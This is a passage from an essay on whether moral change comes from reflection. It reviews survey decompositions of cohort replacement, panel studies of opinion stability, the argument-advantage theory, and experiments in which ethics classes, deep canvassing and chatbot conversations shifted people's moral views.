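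Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, gives two replies to this objection. The first is that it applies to everything, since people also judge old science by present science and have no other standards to use. The second compares moral change to a society of chess players who slowly take up poker. If they woke up one morning as poker players, their contempt for chess would not be evidence that poker is better. But if some players were unhappy with chess, tried a few new rules, liked the results and added more, then they learned something, and their preference for poker is some evidence in its favor.

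The second reply is good where the history fits it. The Quakers who gave up their slaves could explain the change by standards they had held all along. The Saxons whom Charlemagne converted by force were more like people who wake up as poker players. So the reply can't show that a trend was progress until we know how the trend came about, which is what is in dispute.

Huemer starts from the fact that values converged, not from the assumption that they improved, so his inference is not simply circular. He adds that liberal values do not look like a typical bias, because equality goes against people's tendency to favour their own families and nations. But Cofnas has shown how equality can serve the interests of a majority. Huemer's choice of issues is also open to question, since a Confucian would have listed mourning and respect for parents and seen centuries of decline in Europe.

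### Truth, prosperity and reflected values

If Huemer is right that the trend tracks truth, some of the views people would reach after much more reflection would strike them today as absurd, just as toleration of atheists struck Locke, so their shock would be weak evidence against those views. This supports step 4 if "alien" means reaching different verdicts. But it also limits how alien reflected values could become. Huemer thinks liberalism is already close to the truth, so further reflection should lead people to extend their concern for equality and dignity rather than abandon it. They might, perhaps, extend it to foreigners in ways that would now seem extravagant. On his view, reflection would be very unlikely to produce values that made the world worthless by present standards.

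If prosperity or power explains the trend, it is weak evidence about reflected values. People might be liberal because they are safe and because the poor can vote, and they might become less liberal if either changed. Such values could become very different without anyone having reflected on them. The survey evidence fits this explanation fairly well, since countries with similar incomes have similar values, but it doesn't show whether prosperity or liberal values came first. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* contrasts the theory that people become individualistic and tolerant after they become prosperous with the theory that economies could grow only after reason and humanism had displaced ethnocentrism and strict religious custom. Prosperity could also promote reflection, because it pays for schools, books and free time.

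If people made their values more consistent but there were no independent moral truths, the result would depend on the values they started with. Societies with different starting points could all reflect carefully and still end up far apart, and each society's reflected values might be alien to the others, at least in their verdicts. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also have doubts about whether future people would converge on the right values.

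Sauer thinks people in all cultures and periods have shared their most basic values, so there is no convergence for realism to explain. This view is close to hypothesis C. If he is right, the long trend changed people's verdicts and institutions far more than it changed what they cared about. Prosperity, pressure and argument can all leave a country with the same laws, so choosing between these explanations requires looking at how individuals change their minds.

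## What opinion surveys show about how values change

Public opinion can change even if no individual changes their mind, because old people die and young people with other views take their place. Researchers call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born within a given span of years. It matters for step 2, the claim that reflection caused much of moral change. People who give up an old view may have reflected on it, but cohort replacement works through people who never held the view and so had nothing to revise, even if earlier generations argued about it. Surveys that repeat the same questions for decades can help distinguish cohort replacement from individuals changing their minds.

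### Splitting a trend into two parts

Suppose a survey asks about some policy in two different years. Let pₖ be the share of the adult population that belongs to cohort k, and yₖ the percentage of that cohort in favour. The change in the national average Y is then

ΔY = Σ (average pₖ × Δyₖ) + Σ (average yₖ × Δpₖ),

where each average is over the two years and each sum is over all cohorts. The first sum is the part of the change that happened within cohorts, and the second is the part due to replacement.

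According to The Economist's *Talkin’ ’bout my generation*, American support for same-sex marriage rose between 2004 and 2019 from 20 to 49 percent among people born in 1928–45, and from 45 to 78 percent among those born after 1980. If the older group made up 60 percent of the two groups' combined adult numbers in 2004 and 20 percent in 2019, average support across the two groups rose by 42.2 points, from 30 to 72.2 percent. Those shares are roughly right, since many members of the older group died in those years and most people born after 1980 were still children in 2004.

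| Cohort | Change within the cohort | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1928–45 | 0.4 × 29 = 11.6 | 34.5 × (−0.4) = −13.8 |
| Born after 1980 | 0.6 × 33 = 19.8 | 61.5 × 0.4 = 24.6 |
| Sum | 31.4 | 10.8 |

About three quarters of the rise came from change within the cohorts. The older group's shares of 0.6 and 0.2 are rough estimates, but the main result does not depend on them. Support rose by about 30 points in every generation, and the generations' average shares add up to one, so the first sum for the whole country must also be about 30 points.

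In 1972, 42 percent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. The share was 55 percent among those born before 1928 and 25 percent among the youngest adults. By 2019 the national figure had fallen to about a quarter, yet The Economist found that opinion within each birth cohort had hardly changed. Nearly all of the 17-point fall therefore came from younger cohorts replacing older ones, as did most of the liberal shift in American opinion since 1972.

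### Same-sex marriage from 1996 to 2026

Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 27 percent of American adults wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages in 1996. Support reached 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 69 percent in 2024 and 65 percent in May 2026. The share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, and has since fallen to 62 percent.

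*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reviews several proposed causes of the long rise. Public debate turned from religion to civil rights, many more people learned that a friend or relative was gay, and legalisation in some states may have attached a stigma to opposition. These causes differ in how much they support step 2. People reflect when they weigh an argument about equal rights or reconsider their view after learning that a happily settled cousin is gay, but not when they drop a view because it has become embarrassing.

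Most of the recent fall was among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage went from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026. Support among independents fell by six points to 67 percent, and among Democrats it stayed at 87 percent. Some of the Republican fall may come from a change in who calls themselves a Republican rather than from people changing their minds about marriage. But people moving between parties cannot lower the national figure, and cohort replacement was probably still pushing it up. If the polls are accurate, some adults who used to support same-sex marriage have turned against it.

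Gallup notes that support for same-sex marriage declined while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes. Few, if any, new arguments against same-sex marriage seem to have appeared after 2022. The reversal therefore looks more like a response to political leaders than a result of reflection, and some of the earlier rise may have been a response to leaders too.

### Do adults change their minds?

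The decomposition follows cohorts, not individuals. To find out whether particular people change, researchers need a panel, a survey that questions the same people several times. Between 2006 and 2014 the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972, ran three panels that each questioned people three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used them to compare two models of how a person answers the same question at time t:

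- **Active updating:** yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + νₜ. People start from their previous answer and adjust it in response to new influences, ν. The change carries over to the next answer.
- **Settled dispositions:** yₜ = U + νₜ. People have a fixed baseline, U. New influences can move an answer away from it, but the effect does not last.

If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their dispositions are settled, both earlier answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

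E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁],

where β measures how predictable the answers are at all. A φ of 0.5 means no updating, and values closer to 1 mean more of it.

One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes had been errors or passing moods, about half of them, or 129, would have been repeated in the third interview, but 147 were. So only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change. Yet this question had a φ of 0.62, higher than that of three quarters of the items in the study.

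Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items and found no evidence of updating on 75 of them. On most of the others, φ was below 0.6. At most 5 percent of people appeared to make a lasting change on any item. Some updating was confined to the young. For example, people over 30 showed none on whether doctors may let terminally ill patients die. Kiley and Vaisey infer that most views on gender, race and family form before the age of 18, but they could not observe this directly because the panels included only adults.

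Behaviour was more likely than opinion to change lastingly. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later. Among moral issues, gay rights was the most striking exception, with lasting changes in opinion on all six survey questions. Leading Democrats, including Barack Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage during those years, and Kiley and Vaisey think the issue's prominence made people more willing to reconsider. They attribute the rise in support for legal marijuana over the same period mainly to younger cohorts replacing older ones.

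Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked the result with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed the same 183 items separately in each panel, which gave 536 data sets. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of these and a model of active updating in 16 percent, while the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three panels for only three items, none of them a moral opinion: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars.

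### The limits of panel data

The 2020 method could miss a wave of persuasion that reached the whole country, because if everybody moved the same distance in the same direction, the shift would appear in α and not in φ. This is less likely given the 2021 study, in which a model with no lasting change in individuals and no change in the average fitted 83 percent of the data sets acceptably.

A more serious problem is that four years is a short time. If 1 percent of adults made a lasting change every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move 20 points in forty years. Real changes partly cancel out, so the actual shift would be smaller, but a rate too low for a panel to detect reliably could still matter over a lifetime.

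Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, point out that an average also conceals how the change came about. They write the average change in a panel as

R × S × D,

where R is the proportion of people who changed, S is how far they moved on average, and D is the proportion of changers who moved up minus the proportion who moved down. Suppose average support rises by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps 60 percent of people each moved up by a tenth of the scale. Perhaps 6 percent went from complete opposition to complete support. Or perhaps 30 percent moved by 0.4, three quarters of them up and one quarter down.

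Survey answers contain so much error that the same data can fit very different estimates of how many people changed their views and by how much. Keskintürk and colleagues show that a shift in attitudes to marijuana could reflect either a large group becoming somewhat more favourable or a small group switching sides. Researchers can narrow down these estimates by surveying the same people repeatedly, but they can identify which people changed only under very restrictive conditions. This makes it hard to tell whether reflection was responsible. A few people who reversed their view might be able to name the argument that persuaded them, but millions who each drifted slightly probably could not.

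### The theory of argument advantage

If adults seldom change their minds, it may seem that arguments can have little to do with moral change. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and Irina Vartanova, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, think arguments nevertheless determine its direction. Their theory, as they describe it in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022), makes four assumptions:

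1. In everyday life, people hear arguments for different moral views.
2. Nearly everyone accepts arguments that appeal to harm, violence, fairness or liberty. Arguments that appeal to authority, loyalty or purity carry weight mainly with conservatives.
3. People on both sides of an issue agree about which kinds of argument support which view.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument they accept, as Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested in an experiment.

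A view has an argument advantage if the widely accepted kinds of argument support it better than they support its opposite. To measure this, the researchers ask people for their own view on an issue, and then which arguments could justify each side. For example, if a participant thinks that harm and fairness can justify a "yes" and that only liberty can justify a "no", two of the four widely accepted kinds of argument support "yes" and one supports "no". Their score for "yes" is therefore 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The argument advantage is the average score over all participants, and can range from −1 to 1. Across 27 issues, liberals' and conservatives' scores correlated at 0.92, so participants were not simply crediting their own side with the better arguments.

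Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, express the theory as a model of a population of liberals and conservatives. Let L and C be the proportions of each group who hold the favoured view, and M the proportion of the whole population. In each period, a person has a probability d of hearing an argument for someone else's view. If that view differs from their own, it persuades them with probability s, except that liberals who already hold the favoured view abandon it only with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. The changes from one period to the next are

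ΔL = ds[(1 − L)M − (1 − a)L(1 − M)],

ΔC = ds(M − C).

Suppose that half of the population is liberal, that half of each group holds the favoured view, that a is 0.4 and that ds is 0.1. In the first period, support rises by one percentage point among liberals and does not change among conservatives. From then on, conservatives hear the favoured view slightly more often than its opposite, because more liberals hold it, and they begin to adopt it too. Given enough time, even a small advantage leads everyone to adopt the view.

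The researchers first tested the model in 2019 against 44 years of American polling. The polling covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Views with stronger support from arguments about harm and fairness gained ground faster. Opinion on same-sex marriage moved quickly because the case for it rests on fairness, while the case against it rests on authority and purity. Opinion moved more slowly on euthanasia, which has strong arguments on both sides. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 35 policies, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support. If the relationship is linear, argument advantage accounts for about 62 percent of the variation in trends.

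The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using the World Values Survey and similar sources, and found a correlation of 0.63. The theory failed most clearly on equal rights for legal immigrants, which lost support even though the widely accepted arguments favour them. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose slightly in the countries with data, although the arguments are against it.

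These correlations do not show that arguments caused the trends. The researchers measured argument advantage recently, after much of the change had happened, and they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether the advantage stays the same over time. There is some reason to doubt that it does. When Bentham defended sex between men in the 1780s, he had to answer claims that it weakened soldiers and reduced the population, which are both claims about harm. In a survey then, the other side might have had the advantage.

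Evidence about discussion tests the mechanism more directly. If arguments change minds, liberals who often talk about politics should be more likely to hold the favoured views than liberals who seldom do. Eriksson and colleagues found this pattern in two large American surveys, and it was stronger on issues where the favoured view had a larger advantage. Conservatives who often talked about politics differed little from those who seldom did, as the model predicts. But causation could also run the other way, since people with firm liberal views may enjoy political discussion more.

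### Forecasts made in advance

A theory that fits past trends may do so only because its authors knew the trends, so a forecast is a better test. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published predictions for 102 opinions before the next General Social Survey came out. They assumed that the log odds of holding an opinion change at a steady rate that depends on its argument advantage. If y is the proportion of people who hold the opinion at the start, the forecast for τ years later is

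logit(y) + (α + β × advantage) × τ,

where logit(y) = log(y/(1 − y)). Using log odds keeps forecasts between 0 and 100 percent. They estimated α and β from trends across many issues at once, so every issue with the same advantage received the same predicted rate of change.

Because of the pandemic, the survey was delayed from 2020 to 2021 and used an online questionnaire instead of in-person interviews. The response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. The survey covered 60 of the 102 opinions, and Strimling and colleagues compared their forecasts for these with a forecast of no change and a forecast that past trends would continue.

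| Forecast | Mean squared error | Typical error (its square root) | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 29.7 | 5.4 points | 68% |
| Past trends continue | 29.7 | 5.4 points | 60% |
| No change | 32.7 | 5.7 points | – |

The theory passed its authors' test by predicting more accurately than a forecast of no change, but its typical error was only about a quarter of a point smaller. It explained 13 percent of the variation in how much opinions changed. Its predictions of the direction of change were more impressive, though the 60 opinions fall into only 21 themes, so they are not 60 independent tests.

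Strimling and colleagues attribute some of the misses to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the United States Capitol, which nobody could have predicted from a list of arguments. When they excluded 14 items connected to these events, the theory predicted the right direction 76 percent of the time, explained 39 percent of the variation and made better predictions than past trends did. But they chose which items to exclude after seeing the results, so the improvement is weaker evidence than the original test. Three years is also a short time to test a theory about slow change. In a test on older data, forecasts for 2018 made from 2010 opinion figures had a typical error of 4.5 points, against 6.7 for a forecast of no change. Strimling and colleagues have published predictions up to 2030, which will be a fairer test.

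The recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the model, conservative support for a view that conservatives favour falls only if the view is less popular among liberals than among conservatives. Republican support began to fall from 55 percent when Democratic support was 87 percent, though Democrats are not exactly the model's liberals. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, report that liberals and conservatives have both moved in the liberal direction on a wide range of issues. If so, the reversal may be a temporary effect of politics, which the theory is not meant to explain. If the reversal lasted for decades, it would be strong evidence against the theory.

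### Arguments and the young

Kiley and Vaisey found that most adults hardly change their views, while the 2025 study describes argument advantage as working within a generation. These claims may be compatible, because the theory requires only that people sometimes change their minds, and small net movements can add up over decades. But even slow persuasion of adults cannot explain the trend on an issue like communist books, where opinion within cohorts barely changed for 47 years.

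Alternatively, arguments may work mainly on the young. A teenager with no settled view about a practice may hear one side appeal to harm and fairness and the other mostly to authority, find the first more convincing, and keep that view for life. Argument advantage would still predict the direction of change, but most of the change would come from younger cohorts replacing older ones. To test this, researchers could separate differences between cohorts from change within them on each issue, and see whether argument advantage predicts the differences better.

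Young people can also absorb moral views without weighing any arguments. Downey (2026) found that opposition to doctor-assisted suicide among Americans fell from more than 40 percent in the earliest cohorts to 20 percent among people born in 2006. He suggests that people may infer what is right and wrong from the laws they grow up with, so gradual legalisation makes each new cohort more accepting. This would produce much the same trend as persuasion by argument. People who grew up under the new law may have accepted the practice without much reflection, even if those who campaigned for the law reflected a great deal.

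If opinions changed mainly because younger generations replaced older ones, the history of moral change is a poor guide to what any one person would think after long reflection. It shows what people believed after growing up with different laws, parents and arguments. Someone born in 1920 who wanted to ban communist books, and still wanted to in old age, was not moving toward a more tolerant view. Perhaps better or longer reflection would have led them there, but the survey provides no evidence of it. This weakens the support that opinion trends give to steps 2 and 3, except on issues such as gay rights, where many adults changed their minds.

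### New verdicts from old values

The theory of argument advantage supports hypothesis C, that basic values stayed roughly where they were, even though it gives arguments a large role. In the model, neither the arguments nor the kinds of argument people accept change. People care about harm, fairness and liberty as much at the end as at the start. They change their verdict on a practice because someone points out how those concerns apply to it.

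As with Fred and the diamond, this shift can come from reflection without any change in basic values. A person in 1972 who opposed same-sex marriage already believed it was wrong to treat people unfairly, so they could have understood the reason for the later majority view.

Like Huemer's account, the theory suggests a limit on step 4. If it remained true far into the future, the views that won would be those best supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and people today would know the kind of reason behind them. But this result is partly assumed, because the model cannot represent people who come to care about something new or stop caring about harm. Surveys cannot show whether such changes happen, because a few decades of yes-or-no answers about marriage or abortion are much better evidence of which verdicts changed than of what people value for its own sake.

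## Experiments on moral argument and the views of professional philosophers

Surveys show which opinions changed, but rarely why. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who hears an argument, so a later difference between those who heard it and those who didn't is probably due to the argument. Such experiments test step 2, the claim that reflection caused much of moral change, but only on a small scale, because few follow participants for more than a few months. Professional philosophers have thought about moral questions for much longer, but they weren't randomly assigned to do so, and their views may differ from other people's for reasons other than reflection.

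### Arguments that fit the listener

Jansson and Strimling tested an assumption of the argument-advantage theory, that some kinds of moral argument persuade nearly everyone and others only conservatives. In the experiment, described in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, 375 Americans reported their values and politics and took positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. The researchers then gave them brief arguments, some appealing to care or fairness and others to authority, loyalty or respect for tradition. Arguments about care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while those about authority, loyalty and tradition moved only conservatives. People's values were a better predictor than their political affiliation of which arguments would work on them.

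This is direct evidence that arguments can change moral opinions, though opinions that shift right after someone reads an argument may shift back. Like the theory itself, the evidence fits hypothesis C, that basic values stayed roughly the same. Liberals who gave little weight to authority did not start caring about it when they read an argument that appealed to it.

### Teaching students about meat

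In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied conduct as well as opinion. They divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video with footage from factory farms. The other group did the same with an essay by Singer on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

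About a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, against 29 percent of the charity group. To compare results across experiments, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation s, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s.

The meat group averaged 0.12 and the charity group −0.46 on a scale from −3 to +3. The standard deviation was about 1.67, so the groups differed by about 0.35 standard deviations (d = 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the meat group would be more critical of factory farming than a random member of the charity group about 60 percent of the time.

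Campus dining cards recorded what 495 of the students bought. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. The researchers later estimated that the effect lasted at least several weeks. They had also given students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third used them. In each group, 10 percent of the students who used a voucher chose a meal without meat.

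Singer's essay on charity, which argues that spending on luxuries is wrong when the money could save a life, seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect. Students who had read it were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had read about meat (d = −0.25). They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

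All the teaching assistants who taught about meat were vegetarians, so students may have been following a teacher they liked. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the study with 730 students and assistants of varied diets. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent (d = 0.43). Every student studied meat, however, so there was no control group for opinion. Opinions also moved among students whose assistants said they ate meat. Half the students watched the factory-farm video, with no detectable effect on their opinions. Among the 113 students with usable card records, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 percent, while it stayed constant among 226 students outside the classes.

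These are probably the clearest experimental examples of an argument changing what people do. Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. This argument appeals to a concern most students already had, so their change of mind is evidence for step 2 but not for a change in basic values.

Classmates also influenced one another. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Between 5 and 79 percent did so, depending on the class. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

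The change in diet may also wear off. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and two other economists, who taught students about the effects of meat on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of the students' campus meals, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

### Stories on the doorstep

Political campaigners have also tried deep canvassing, in which they listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters. The journal *Science* retracted an earlier study of deep canvassing on same-sex marriage after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague showed that its data were not credible. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, then tested the method in South Florida. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged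 them for being different, and encouraged them to see how this resembled transgender people's experiences. Voters in the control group talked about recycling.

The conversations made people more accepting of transgender people (d = 0.16 among all 501 who came to the door), and the effect lasted at least three months. The researchers also showed voters advertisements attacking a law against discrimination. Support for the law fell in both groups but stayed higher among those who had talked about transgender people. The effect of the advertisements had disappeared by the three-month survey.

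*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested whether the stories were necessary. Canvassers in Tennessee and California reached 2,374 voters and talked with most of them about immigrants living in the United States without permission. In the full version, the canvasser and voter exchanged stories about immigrants they knew and about times when someone had shown them compassion. The canvasser also corrected misconceptions and gave arguments. The short version left out the stories.

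The full version reduced hostility to these immigrants by d = 0.08, and some effect remained after about four and a half months. The arguments alone had no detectable effect (d = 0.02). Voters strongly supported 33 percent of the proposed policies after the full version, compared with 29 percent in a control group. This small average effect fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that few adults make lasting changes to their opinions.

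The full conversations lasted 11 minutes on average and the short ones five, so extra time might explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did not work better in a second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people. In that experiment, voters who only heard stories in a video changed as much as voters who also exchanged their own (d = 0.08 for both). Kalla and Broockman later attributed the effect to "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experience of someone in the other group (*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, 2023).

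Some effects of deep canvassing fade sooner. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports on conversations about sending fewer people to jail. Support for doing so was higher a week later, but the effect persisted only to a limited extent, both after voters heard opposing arguments and after six months.

Stories can be part of reflection. Someone who hears what a frightened family went through learns a fact, and someone who recalls needing compassion and then sees that an immigrant needs it too removes an inconsistency in their own views. But a friendly stranger who listens well may also make people more agreeable, whatever the merits of the case. The experiment on immigration therefore counts against the idea that five minutes of argument can change a firm political opinion, but much less against step 2. The students in Riverside had longer to think, and Schwitzgebel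 and colleagues chose the topic of meat partly because students' opinions about it were probably not yet fixed.

### Discussing morality with a language model

Researchers can use language models to give many people the same kind of conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version argued from deontology, the view that people must follow certain moral rules even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that acts should be judged by their effect on everyone's well-being.

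The researchers measured both inclinations separately. In some dilemmas a harmful act would save more people than it hurt, so the two theories disagree. In others it would do more harm than good, so both condemn it. If r is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first kind of dilemma and R the share in the second, the standard method estimates

U = R − r,  D = r / (1 − U),

where U is the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. A person who rejects 60 percent of the acts in the first kind and 90 percent in the second has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86.

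Each group moved toward its model's theory. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large, but people answered the same twenty dilemmas each time and may have remembered some of their answers. In a second experiment, the conversations also influenced people's views on social and political policies.

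Each person heard a randomly assigned theory, so those who became more utilitarian would probably have become more deontological with the other model. This supports step 3, that reflection can lead people to values they would have found alien, but only in the weak sense that "alien" values are ones that give different verdicts. It also suggests that the values people reach may depend on who guides their reflection.

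Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also moved people in both directions. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts they rated high and a stricter view of acts they rated low. Overall, ratings shifted modestly in the direction the chatbot argued for (d = 0.18), and the shift was larger two weeks later (d = 0.41). The researchers report much larger effects, some above 2, when they analyze the two directions separately. Those effects could be inflated because extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again. Teng and colleagues say they ruled this out, but with so few participants, the overall figures are a safer guide.

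Larger experiments have found smaller effects. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to no chat or to a short chat about transgender rights with GPT-4o, which tailored its arguments to each person's values. Support rose by between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* reports effects of 0.12 and 0.14 among 1,108 adults, and some reduction in prejudice was still detectable after five weeks. Opinions changed most in conversations where the model told a concrete story about an immigrant, while purely informational exchanges did not predict any change. However, the experiment did not randomly assign which conversations contained a story, so this is weaker evidence than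 Kalla and Broockman's comparison.

None of these results shows that people weighed the arguments. In an experiment published in 2026, a language model gave people moral advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have put people off. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) describes conversations with a chatbot about free trade and letting people sell their kidneys. People who remembered the conversation vividly were more likely to have changed their attitudes, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Some had apparently kept a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. That is closer to deference than to reflection, and much of the moral change that took place in churches, schools and newspapers may have happened the same way.

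### How philosophers divide

Philosophers are harder to accuse of not weighing arguments. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 of them, mostly at universities in English-speaking countries, about 100 philosophical questions. About 32 percent accepted or leaned toward deontology and 31 percent toward consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Another 37 percent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

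The philosophers also disagreed about eating meat. About 48 percent thought it permissible in ordinary circumstances, 27 percent thought it wrong but accepted eating eggs and dairy products, and 18 percent thought eating any of these wrong. They agreed more about capital punishment, which about 75 percent called impermissible and 18 percent permissible. Many philosophers who disagree about the basis of morality must therefore agree that executions are wrong, just as Kant and Beccaria could both condemn the quartering of Damiens.

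Decades of reflection can leave well-informed people with different basic values, which is some evidence that reflected values differ from person to person. It is weaker evidence that those values are alien in any strong sense, because most people can see why someone would object to eating animals, even if they eat meat themselves.

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing avoids pain and deprives nobody of pleasure. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and that it would be better if humanity died out, though he does not advocate killing people to bring this about.

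A world that followed Benatar's advice would eventually contain no friendship, art or pleasure, so his view comes close to being "alien" in the sense of leading to worthless results. Yet he starts from a concern about suffering that nearly everyone shares. His book shows that people can reach such a conclusion through careful reflection, although very few philosophers who have examined his argument accept it.

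### What ethicists do

Schwitzgebel has also studied whether ethicists live differently from other professors. He and Joshua Rust asked American professors about regularly eating the meat of mammals, and published the results in 2014. Sixty percent of ethicists called it morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the rest. These differences in what they ate were too small to rule out chance.

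Schwitzgebel and colleagues also report that ethicists behaved no better in comparisons of giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and stealing library books. Ethicists were also no less likely to join the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and likewise found little difference in conduct, except that the ethicists held stricter views on eating meat and reported eating less of it.

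Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, not good by an absolute standard. An ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong may then conclude that everyone behaves worse than the ethicist had thought, and carry on eating it. This would also help explain why pledges varied so much between classes in Riverside. If he is right, reflection could change what people believe long before it changes a practice.

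Philosophers' judgements are also less settled than their training might suggest. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers as much as other academics. Asking them to pause and consider the case in different ways did not reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the question. The order of the dilemmas is irrelevant to how they should be judged, so even expert reflection fails to correct for some arbitrary influences.

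### Who becomes a philosopher

Differences between ethicists and other professors need not come from studying ethics. People who already worry about animals may be drawn to a subject in which they can argue about them. Suppose that studying ethics changed nobody's mind about meat, and that selection alone explained why 60 percent of ethicists but 19 percent of professors in other fields condemned eating it. The odds of choosing ethics over another field would then have to be

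(0.60 / 0.40) / (0.19 / 0.81) ≈ 6.4

times as high for people who already condemned eating meat as for people who did not. That is a large difference, but not an impossible one. More than half of the teaching assistants in the first Riverside study were vegetarians while they were still graduate students, so if philosophy persuaded them, it did so early.

Selection continues after people enter the field. Students who find philosophical arguments silly tend to leave, and departments hire people who can defend a position in an original way, which rewards disagreement. Training also has some effect. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez compared more than 600,000 American college students and found that philosophy majors ended up better at verbal and logical reasoning, after accounting for their initial abilities. But better reasoning could lead people to different moral views or make them better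 at defending the ones they have. The Riverside experiments are more informative about opinion, because students did not know when they enrolled that they would be studying meat.

### From minutes to centuries

A small effect can become large if it lasts and later arguments push the same way. Suppose that someone hears one good argument a year, that each moves their opinion by e standard deviations, and that they keep a share k of any earlier movement from one year to the next. After n years their opinion has moved by

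e(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

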